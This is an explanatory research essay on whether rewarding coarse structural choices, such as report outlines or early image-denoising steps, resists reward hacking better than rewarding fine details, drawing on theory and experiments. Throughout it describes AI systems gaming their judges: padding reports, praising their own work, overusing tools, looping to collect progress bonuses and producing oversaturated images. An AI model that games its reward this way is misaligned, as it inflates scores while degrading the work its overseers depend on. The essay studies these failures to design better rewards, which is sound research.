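# Does rewarding coarse structural decisions resist gaming better than rewarding fine details?

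## What it means to reward a structural choice or a detail

Many AI systems learn from scores. The system produces an output, a judge gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge can be a person, a program that runs tests, a language model that grades answers, or a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. All of these judges make mistakes, and hard enough training tends to exploit them. The score then goes up while what the designers wanted stays the same or gets worse, which is called reward hacking, or gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to compression. A judge reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and the fabrication is easier to produce.

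One suggested defence against gaming is to have the reward shape only large choices. This may help if the judge's mistakes mostly involve details, such as a flattering phrase or a glossy texture. Whether it works depends a good deal on what "large" means, because "coarse reward" can refer to at least three different things.

### A report, an outline and a judge

Suppose a system writes a report. It first chooses an outline, which sets the sections, their order and the searches to run for each one. Then it writes the sentences, and a judge scores the result. Choosing the outline is a coarse decision because it fixes the structure of everything that follows, while choosing a word within that structure is a fine decision.

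In *DecomposeR*, Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) built such a system on a language model with eight billion parameters. A planner writes the research plan as a graph. Some nodes hold web searches, others hold the brief for a section, and the last holds the brief for the whole answer. An answerer then writes the sections and the report.

The familiar kind of gaming happens at the sentence stage. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that judges of creative writing encourage models to write longer responses and to add passages justifying or praising their own work. A model trained with a judge that outputs a single score wrote responses about 45% longer than those of the paper's main model, and its self-explanations were seven times as long. The two models differed in both judge and training method.

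The reports of Hussain and colleagues also grew gradually longer. Their reward favours length indirectly, whether or not the extra text helped the reader. Parts of it measure what fraction of the words in the planned key points, or in the section drafts, appear in the text, and adding words can never lower that fraction. This weakens their argument that the increase was not gaming, which rests on the fact that no term in their reward measures length.

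The outline stage can be gamed too. In the same system, 40% of the plan's score is for coverage. For each item on a list of what a good report should cover, a program finds the plan entry closest in meaning and gives credit based on how close it is. A planner could earn much of that credit by putting the likely items in its headings, without planning searches that would find the evidence. Hussain and colleagues concede that such matching can over-credit text that is similar but incomplete. A smaller part of the score rises with the number of searches, as 1 − 1/k for k searches, regardless of what they return. These weaknesses don't seem to have made the plans worse overall. When an outside model, GPT-4.1, wrote reports from the plans, those based on plans made after reward training scored 39.8 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of report-writing tasks, compared with 35.4 for those based on plans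 made before it. But the judge scores the plan before any report exists, so it can't check whether the report will be true.

### Three things "coarse" can refer to

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn scores into changes in a model. In the version that Hussain and colleagues use, the system makes six attempts at the same task. Each attempt has an advantage: its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens (the word-pieces that a language model writes) in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Most set-ups also penalise drift, so that training maximises the average of

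r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the judge's score for output y on task x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the trained model π have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The level of judging is the scale at which the judge evaluates the work, which could be the whole report, the outline, a section or a sentence. The level of updating is the scale of the decisions that training may change, which in a language model is determined by the tokens included in the update. When Hussain and colleagues train their planner, the update includes only the tokens the planner wrote and gives each one the same advantage.

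The level at which output is judged can easily differ from the level at which the model is updated. One could score the finished report and apply the result to the outline tokens alone. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) does nearly this for agents, rewarding a planner by how much its plan helps two other models, one expert and one novice, complete the task. One could also score every sentence and apply the total to the whole report, including the outline. Sentence-level judging would then shape the structure, and an outline that invites many easy sentences would score well however badly it served the reader. *CODA* (2025), a system for operating a computer, also combines fine judging with coarse updating. Training changes only its planner, but the reward depends on whether the single action that follows, such as a click, matches a labelled correct one.

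Experiments often change both the structural level and the detail level at once, so their results are hard to interpret. Hussain and colleagues compared their two-stage training with joint training, and the two-stage version scored 3.7 to 4.7 points higher on three benchmarks. In joint training, one score for the final answer updated the planner and answerer together. In two-stage training, the planner first received scores for the plan alone, and the answerer later received scores for its sections and the report. This is decent evidence for staging, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from the change in judging or the change in updating, and the benchmarks measured quality rather than gaming.

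The remaining meaning is how finely the score itself is graded, which has nothing to do with structure. A judge of whole reports can return pass or fail, one of five levels, or a decimal such as 7.3418. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine scores can reflect meaningless differences, which a model can then learn in training. For a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner, one popular reward model gave correct names scores as far apart as −1.3 and −19.3, and ranked one of them below a player who had not won. The same team built a reward model from preferences that were 80% about following instructions and 20% about sounding tentative. Training on its raw scores produced answers that were stuffed with "possibly" and less correct. Sorting near-equal scores into levels before training curbed both problems. *Echo-N1* (2025), on empathetic dialogue,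 also found that discrete scores delayed hacking.

However, rounding can leave the model with nothing to learn from a group of attempts. If they all pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a pass/fail reward as two plateaus with a cliff between them. It also reports that a search agent rewarded on a continuous scale for word overlap with the right answer ended up calling its tools excessively. Results about rounding aren't evidence about rewarding outlines, because either a rounded or a continuous score can be applied to an outline or to details as small as commas.

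### Images, steps and subgoals

Image generators separate coarse decisions from fine ones unusually cleanly, because they make them at different times. A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with random noise. The mixture at stage t is x_t = α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε, where x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and the weights α_t and σ_t set the proportions. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Flow models learn a velocity that carries noise towards a picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion and flow models as views of one method that refines coarse structure into detail.

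Broad shapes emerge before fine texture because most of the power in a natural image lies in its low spatial frequencies, which carry those shapes, while the noise is equally strong at every frequency. The noise therefore hides fine texture until late in generation. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the compressed representations that modern image and video models use. An older experiment in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) showed the order by changing one word of the prompt partway through generation. Switching from "balls" to "mugs" after the first interval produced mugs where the balls would have been, and switching to a third word for the last interval changed only the surface texture.

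"Early means coarse" needs a qualification. It is safe to assume that layout comes before texture, but not that meaning comes before layout. In *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured when each feature enters by comparing how well a model removes noise with and without being told that feature. For spatial frequencies in ordinary pixels, coarse came before fine. They also looked at the kind of object, its outline and its edges. The order of these varied with the representation, and only one of the four representations they tried clearly showed the kind of object first, then the outline, then the edges. In pixels, the outline entered earlier and more strongly than the kind of object.

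An image judge normally scores the finished picture, but training can apply that score to only the early generation steps or only the late ones. This gives the comparison we need, because the steps being updated change while the level of judging stays the same. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the relevant errors in three widely used reward models: one favours reddish tones, one purple images and one overexposure. The paper counts colour among the things that late steps determine, although a tint that covers the whole picture doesn't fit easily under "detail".

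Rewards for text and agents are usually divided into outcome and process rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the end result. In *WebAnchor* (2026), the part of the web agent that carries out the plan gets a 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and a 0 otherwise. A process reward scores the steps, and a model that learns to do this scoring is a process reward model, or PRM. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) used both kinds to train a report writer, first with separate rewards for planning, searching, writing and deciding when to stop, then with one score for the whole report that trained all of these together. Its overall result on DeepResearch Bench rose from 46.73 to 48.81 after the separate rewards and to 50.11 after the whole-report score. To guard against hacking, *R2-Write* (2026) counts the process reward only when the answer's own reward is positive. A process reward covers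 a smaller piece of the output than an outcome reward does, but that piece may still be a coarse decision, such as the outline.

A hierarchical agent uses separate policies, or rules for choosing the next move, for coarse and fine decisions. The upper policy, or planner, sets a subgoal. The lower policy, or executor, acts to reach it, and then the planner chooses again. *MATCH* (2026) trains an agent to navigate by following written instructions. It updates the planner on "macro steps" and the executor on the individual decisions inside each sub-task, and calculates advantages separately for the two. *OUTLINEFORGE* (2026) applies hierarchical reinforcement learning to scientific writing, so the report writer is also a hierarchical agent. However, the planner's results depend on the executor's skill. A capable executor can succeed despite a poor subgoal, and the planner then gets credit for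 that subgoal.

### The claim

The claim being tested is that training that changes only coarse decisions loses less true quality to the judge's errors than training that changes fine ones, when both are equally useful.

The claim compares two copies of the report writer scored by the same judge. Training can change only the outlines of one copy and only the sentences of the other. Equal usefulness means that both copies can reach about the same real improvement at their best. As training keeps pushing the judge's score up, the true quality of the outline-trained copy should start to fall later, or fall less, than that of the sentence-trained copy.

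Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the standard account of that fall. They used a large reward model as the measure of true quality and optimized against smaller models trained on its judgments. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. For a system that picks the best of n attempts, the gain in true quality followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight above). The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimization, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n did, so a smaller β is not a good way to state the claim here. The two methods looked much more alike when compared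 by the small model's score, which corresponds to the judge's score here. It is therefore better to compare the quality of the copies' reports at the same rise in the judge's score.

Human readers or a judge not used in training have to answer that. If they prefer the outline-trained copy, and it has also improved on the starting model, the claim gains support. It loses support if the outline-trained copy learns to pad its plans with headings that match the training judge's list while the reports get worse. Disagreement between the training judge and readers does not settle the question by itself. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge that adds the same bonus to every output gets every score wrong but does no damage, because the ranking stays the same. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call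 a judge hackable if some change of behaviour would raise its score and lower true quality, whether or not training ever finds that change.

Training only the outline may look safer merely because an outline has far fewer tokens than a report, so the system changes less. Smaller changes usually mean less gaming, but they also reduce training's other effects. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected true quality much as stopping early would. *ODIN* (2024) found that a stronger penalty kept answers from growing too long, but also held the model near its starting point and lowered its win score against other answers. A fair test therefore needs another copy of the system whose sentences training can also change, with training stopped once it has gained as much as the outline-trained copy. If its reports are just as good, restricting training to outlines has no benefit over stopping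 earlier.

A small change is also not necessarily harmless. Wahi reports that revising a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

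## Theory: when fewer and larger choices leave less to exploit

The simplest theoretical reason to expect less gaming from coarse rewards is that a report has far fewer sensible outlines than possible wordings, so a judge has fewer chances to be badly wrong about the outline. This reason is weak if very large errors are extremely rare, and stronger otherwise. Either way, a lot depends on how large the judge's errors are compared with the real differences between the options.

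### When a judge can safely ignore detail

Skalse and colleagues consider a judge that makes no random errors but leaves out some of what matters. They call its score a proxy for the true reward. In symbols, their test for a hackable proxy is whether the available policies include two, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Without such a pair the proxy is unhackable: it may tie two policies that aren't equally good, but it never puts the worse one ahead.

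Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, and the proxy ignores these differences and gives 1 point for each clean room. The proxy is safe here because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, which is more than any single room, so a higher score always comes with a higher value. It fails if the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined. If the kitchen is worth 3, for example, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but is worth less (2.5 against 3).

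Leaving out a room can also be safe. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that ignores only the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A judge that counts the sections in a report's outline is similar to the proxy that counts rooms. It can safely ignore how much each section matters only if no section is worth more than two others combined.

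The reversal does no harm if the robot can clean all three rooms, since that is the best policy by either measure. It matters only if something, such as a weak battery, forces the robot to choose among them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that allows for harmless reversals. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

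Under the strict definition, the safe case disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose the kitchen is again worth 2. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, on nine days out of ten, averages a score of 0.9 and a value of 1.8. One that cleans only the attic every day averages 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. Average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so if training can nudge all the action probabilities slightly in any direction, any disagreement between the two rewards will show up in some pair of policies. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because their action probabilities can still vary.

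Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each one takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. But knowing that a safe proxy exists doesn't much help a designer who doesn't know the true values. The designer also can't freely choose which differences to ignore. In one example with four policies, a proxy could safely tie the two worst, but none could tie the middle two without tying all four or reversing or separating some other pair.

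Picking one of sixteen fixed plans is a finite problem, so a safe proxy exists for it. But training a planner adjusts the probabilities with which a language model writes plans, and these vary as continuously as the probabilities of words. The theorems therefore give no reason to think coarse decisions are safer. Their standard is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a proxy fails it by reversing a single pair. To estimate how much harm to expect, we need a model that accounts for the size of errors.

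### How much of a higher score is real

Suppose each option has a true value V and the judge scores it as V + E, where the error E is independent of V. V and E are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations s_V and s_E, respectively. A system generates N options at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

Having fewer options does limit the errors. Let M be the largest of N errors with standard deviation σ. For any positive t, e raised to the power of t times the average of M is at most the average of e^(tM), which is at most N·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

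average of M ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). This bound is about 2.4σ for 16 options and 5.3σ for a million. The exact averages are somewhat lower, about 1.8σ and 4.9σ. So with more than 60,000 times as many options, the largest error is on average only two or three times as large.

The highest-scoring option usually isn't the one with the largest error, either. A larger pool also contains better options, and the score partly reflects that. With normal distributions, an option with score u has an average true value of

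u · s_V² / (s_V² + s_E²)

The fraction is the share of the gain that is real, and it doesn't depend on N. Gao and colleagues give an equivalent formula under the name "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The table uses invented numbers. "Judged blind" means the judge scores a plan without seeing what would determine whether it works, such as what its searches will find.

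| What the reward shapes | s_V | s_E | Real share | Average score gain, best of 16 | Real part of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, judged well | 3 | 1 | 90% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Details | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Plans, judged blind | 3 | 4 | 36% | 8.8 | 3.2 |

Raising the number of options for the details from 16 to a million lifts the real gain only to about 1.1, far below the 5.0 from sixteen well-judged plans, and the real share stays at 20%. Blinding the judge cuts the real share for plans from 90% to 36%, even with the same number of plans. At each level, the judge's signal-to-noise ratio, s_V/s_E, therefore matters more than the number of options.

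The comparison looks much the same at an equal rise in the judge's score. A 5-point rise brings 4.5 points of real improvement from well-judged plans, 1.8 from plans judged blind and 1 from details. But the choices in the first and second rows differ in usefulness, since plans are assumed to vary six times as much in true value as details. Much of the difference in results comes from that assumption. If the judge's error on details were a sixth as large, the real share for details would also be 90%.

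### How true quality can fall

In this model, the judge's errors slow the rise in true value as the score increases, but don't reverse it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, "Goldilocks' Law", that a proxy can be worth optimizing a little however little information it carries about the true reward. With independent noise, the initial rate of improvement is proportional to the variance in true value among the policies. This favours rewarding the choices that most affect true value, which may well be the structural ones.

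Yet Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in their experiments. They conclude that either the noise breaks the model's assumptions or some other mechanism is at work. One candidate is a link between the error and the value. Padding, for example, may raise a report's score precisely by making it worse to read. If c is the covariance of V and E, the real share becomes

(s_V² + c) / (s_V² + s_E² + 2c)

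This is negative when the correlation between V and E is below −s_V/s_E. A correlation can't be below −1, so true value can fall in this way only if the errors vary more than the true values do. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and likewise finds that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps improving as long as its variance is larger than the error's.

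With the invented numbers, selecting on details does harm when the correlation is below −0.5, and selecting on blindly judged plans does harm when it is below −0.75. Selecting on well-judged plans does no harm at any correlation. This is decent theoretical support for coarse rewards, but only where the judge can see enough of the plan to keep its errors small.

True quality can also fall when bad outputs get more erratic scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers whose scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The best score in each group grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, picking the best of n first improves accuracy and eventually reduces it. The highest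 wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Here the number of options matters. Suppose the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25. Then n* is about 3,000, so sixteen plans would be well below the turning point and a million wordings far above it. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, n* is about 7, and even sixteen plans are too many. The formula is only a rough guide to where adding options starts to hurt, and it doesn't give the exact n with the highest accuracy.

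### Rare large errors and many small ones

Huge errors are extremely rare when errors follow a normal distribution. They are more common when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can remove the benefit of selection altogether, because an option with a very high score is then most likely to be ordinary and enormously overrated, rather than quite good and somewhat overrated as it would be with normal errors. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options returns to what it was without selection.

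Penalizing KL distance from the starting model doesn't prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove it by taking the outputs that score above a threshold t and raising their combined probability to c/t, for a constant c. These outputs add at least about c to the average score, while the KL distance shrinks towards zero as t grows. With c = 5 and t = 1,000, the model produces such an output only once in 200 attempts. A model that has barely changed by this measure can therefore get nearly all of its higher score from gaming.

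Heavy tails also make the number of options matter more. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the reward from picking the best of n by a quantity of order (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. For normal distributions θ is 2, which gives the square root of log n. If the chance of an error above x is instead e^(−√x), then θ is ½ and the largest error among N options is roughly (ln N)², or about 8 for 16 options and 190 for a million. With this roughly 25-fold difference, limiting training to a short list of plans would offer real protection.

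It isn't clear how often judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of token sequences to test two language reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information) and raised the score by less than 0.03. Both models judged text, and a judge of plans might behave differently. A judge that marks out of ten can't have heavy-tailed errors, but capping scores can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

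Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety if their size depends on the true value. In a counterexample from the same paper, V has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge is exact about options whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the judge's errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from options inside the range, and raising the required score can't push their average true value above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and value explains the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

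Small errors can also add up. Suppose the "details" in the table are 400 separate choices, each with s_V = 0.025 and s_E = 0.05. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviations for the whole output are √400 = 20 times as large, which gives the 0.5 and 1 in the table. Most of the errors cancel in a random output, but picking the highest-scoring of 16 complete outputs adds about 1.6 points of error to the score.

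If training now settles each choice separately by taking the higher-scoring of two options, each choice adds only about 0.03 to the score. But selection pushes all 400 in the same direction, so the errors no longer cancel. The total score rises by about 12.6 points, of which 2.5 are real and 10.1 are error. The real share is still 20%, but the false improvement is much larger than before. Two options at each of 400 places make 2^400 possible outputs, for which the earlier bound on the largest error is about 23.5σ. If each flattering phrase also annoyed the reader slightly, that harm would add up too.

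The argument from counting is stronger when it counts the decisions in an output rather than the options for each decision. A coarse decision may have thousands of options, but one output usually contains few such decisions, so small scoring errors have less chance to accumulate. This advantage shrinks if the plan has forty headings and the judge scores each one. Errors can accumulate in the same way when rewards are summed over reasoning steps. Coarse decisions are also at risk when an agent picks subgoals by noisy estimates of their value, because it can favor subgoals whose value is overestimated.

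### Rewards for progress and the problem of loops

An agent may also exploit rewards for intermediate progress by earning the same reward repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

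*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example in which each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward therefore gives −1 + 3 = 2 points and moving back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1 point. With no time limit or discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If moving back also takes away the 3-point bonus, each round trip loses 2 points, which removes the incentive to loop.

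Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over three moves, the discounted bonuses are

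(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, or "telescope". If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, a completed episode earns a total bonus of −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did along the way. The bonus therefore can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment or only rescales the reward.

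The agent can still collect positive bonuses on parts of a loop. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it is too strong to claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. Telescoping does prevent a policy from raising its total discounted return by looping.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared the two kinds of bonus on small navigation tasks. One bonus rewarded every reduction in distance to the goal and did not penalise moving away. Repeating a six-action loop between two neighbouring squares could earn up to about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and their final policies looped in almost every episode. When the same distances were used in a potential-based bonus, 17 of 20 agents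 learned the task. Both bonuses rewarded equally small steps, so this is strong evidence that the form of the reward caused the failure.

Potential-based shaping works at either level. Ng and colleagues built potentials from distances and also from subgoals, such as the number of flags an agent has collected in the right order. A simpler option at the coarse level is to reward each milestone only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) confirms that one-time bonuses prevent repeated collection, but warns that they can still change which course of action scores best. For instance, an agent might take a wasteful detour for a milestone it didn't need.

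The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Inaccurate potentials can slow learning, but they don't change the ranking of policies, provided they are zero at the end of an episode. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let an AI model supply the potentials.

But slower learning can be a serious problem in practice. In one version of the navigation task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave the agent a narrow view and a potential based on the shortest path. Three of ten agents got stuck in loops and never learned, although all ten learned without shaping. Another task contained lava, which ended the episode. Because the potential was negative elsewhere and zero at the end, stepping into lava brought an immediate bonus. With a potential based on straight-line distance, agents died in 53% of early training episodes, compared with 23%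 without shaping. The theorem compares complete policies by their discounted return, so it doesn't cover what an agent does while it is still learning.

Potential-based shaping also takes the outcome reward as given. *TACO* (2026), which uses it to train language models to use tools, notes that shaping changes where credit goes and how fast it gets there, but not which behavior is optimal under the outcome reward. If the judge of finished reports gives a padded report 8 and a better, shorter one 7, shaping adds the same constant to both and the padded one stays ahead. Good shaping may help the system learn to pad sooner. A designer who wanted the intermediate rewards to correct the final judge, perhaps by penalizing searches that never support a claim, would have to give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

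## Image generators trained on early or late denoising steps

Image generators offer the most direct test of the claim, because training can apply the same judge's score to either the early steps, which set the layout, or the late steps, which set the texture. The clearest such experiment favours early steps, but its result is narrower than it appears, and some other evidence suggests the opposite.

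### Why the first methods trained late steps

Many image judges are neural networks, so their scores have a gradient, the small change to each pixel that would raise the score fastest. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which carries this gradient back through the whole generation process to the generator's weights. Each picture was generated in 50 denoising steps, so the gradient passed back through the network 50 times and could grow out of control. A variant, DRaFT-K, carries the gradient back through only the last K steps. It did substantially better than the full version for the same number of training steps, and K = 1 gave the best score for the computing power it used.

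An earlier method, ReFL, stops generation at a random late step t and estimates the finished picture in one jump:

x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t·ε_θ) / α_t

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t. If x_t is a mixture of a picture x₀ and noise ε, the picture estimated by the jump differs from x₀ by (σ_t/α_t)·(ε − ε_θ). In a flow model, where α_t = 1 − σ_t, the factor σ_t/α_t is 0.25 when the mixture is 20% noise and 19 when it is 95% noise. An early jump therefore magnifies the network's errors so much that the judge would be scoring a badly distorted picture. Clark and colleagues tested a version of ReFL that made the jump during the last 20 of the 50 steps.

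Both methods thus focus on the late steps for stability, accuracy and lower computing demands. But the failure that Clark and colleagues saw affected more than texture. Their fine-tuned models improved at first, then collapsed into producing very similar high-scoring pictures.

Training on late steps can also change what the network does at early steps, because a single network carries out every step using the same weights, with the noise level as one of its inputs. Training only on certain steps therefore limits where the updates come from, but it doesn't guarantee that decisions made at other steps stay the same.

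### How Direct-Align reaches the early steps

Shen and colleagues found a way round the inaccurate jump. Their method, Direct-Align, starts from a finished picture and adds noise to it. Because the method chose that noise, it can recover the picture exactly, however noisy the mixture:

x₀ = (x_t − σ_t·ε) / α_t

Exact recovery would leave the network nothing to learn, so Direct-Align has the network estimate a small part of the noise, Δσ_t, and uses the known noise for the rest. The judge's score is then

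r( (x_t − Δσ_t·ε_θ − (σ_t − Δσ_t)·ε) / α_t )

The picture inside the brackets differs from the original by (Δσ_t/α_t)·(ε − ε_θ). Shen and colleagues tried several values of Δσ_t, including 0.075, which multiplies the noise-prediction error by 1.5 at 95% noise, compared with 19 for the one-step jump. They report that Direct-Align recovers a picture's coarse structure from the first 5% of the process and a nearly indistinguishable copy of the original at 25%. The judge can therefore score a recognisable picture even when training updates an early step.

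The full method adds noise at several levels to the same picture and combines the resulting scores. It gives less weight to the late steps because Shen and colleagues expected them to cause more reward hacking.

### The interval experiment

To compare early and late steps, Shen and colleagues removed that late-step discount and trained the generator separately on the first 25% of noise levels, the last 25%, and the whole range. PickScore, a reward model for images, provided the reward each time. Annotators then checked the three models' pictures for 200 prompts for signs of hacking, such as too much saturation, too much smoothness or missing detail. If any of the three pictures for a prompt showed such signs, annotators marked the worst one as hacked.

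The model trained only on late steps had a significantly higher hacking rate. Training on the whole range also produced considerable hacking, and Shen and colleagues point out that this range includes the late steps. They think the late-trained model probably overfitted to PickScore's bias toward smooth images. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only the choice of interval, not the reason for its effect.

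The comparison kept the method and the judge the same, so it is decent evidence that training on late steps with this judge produces more over-processed pictures than training on early steps. It is weaker evidence of how safe early training is. Annotators could mark only one picture per prompt, so when they marked the late-trained model's picture, the other two models got no mark. The early-trained model could therefore have become worse than the untrained one without collecting many marks, and the comparison did not include the untrained model's pictures.

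The wording of the question also favours training on early steps. Saturation, smoothness and missing detail are faults one would expect from training on late steps. If a model trained on early steps put every subject in the same pose, or left out an object from the prompt, it wouldn't obviously count as hacked.

The paper also doesn't compare early and late training at an equal rise in PickScore, so early training may look safer only because it changed the model less.

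### When people rated realism

In a larger evaluation in the same paper, early training appears to protect less against gaming. Shen and colleagues trained several methods with HPSv2.1, another model of human preferences, and had five annotators rate the pictures for each of 500 prompts. The last two columns show how often annotators gave the top rating, "excellent".

| Method | Steps it trains | HPSv2.1 (training judge) | PickScore | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
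|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX | None | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | One random late step | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | The last step | 0.296 | 22.93 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | A sample from the whole process | 0.297 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | The whole process, with late steps discounted | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | As Direct-Align, with a different reward | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

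FLUX is the starting model, an image generator. DRaFT-LV is DRaFT with K = 1, refined to average the gradient over several noise samples. DanceGRPO is a reinforcement learning method.

Direct-Align trains early steps and discounts late ones, yet annotators rated its pictures excellent for realism less often than the untrained model's. Its score from the training judge had risen, so this looks like hacking, as Shen and colleagues conclude. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, stayed as realistic as the untrained model and scored slightly higher than Direct-Align on HPSv2.1. This is close to the equal-score comparison that the interval experiment lacked, and it favours training the late step.

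This is weak evidence. With 500 prompts, a gap of two or three percentage points may partly be chance. Shen and colleagues wrote their own version of DRaFT-LV, and Direct-Align beat it on automatic measures of image quality and prompt following. ReFL also trains late steps, and its realism fell to 5.5%. The table gives little sign that training early or late steps predicts realism.

Changing the reward made a much bigger difference. SRPO uses the same judge but scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted description such as "realistic" and the other with an unwanted one. The reward is the difference:

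r(x) = f(x)·(C₁ − C₂)

where f(x) is the judge's numerical representation of the picture and C₁ and C₂ represent the two texts. If the judge gives a glossy picture the same bonus whatever the text, the bonus appears in both scores and cancels. In the terms of the signal-and-noise model above, SRPO reduces s_E, the spread of the judge's errors.

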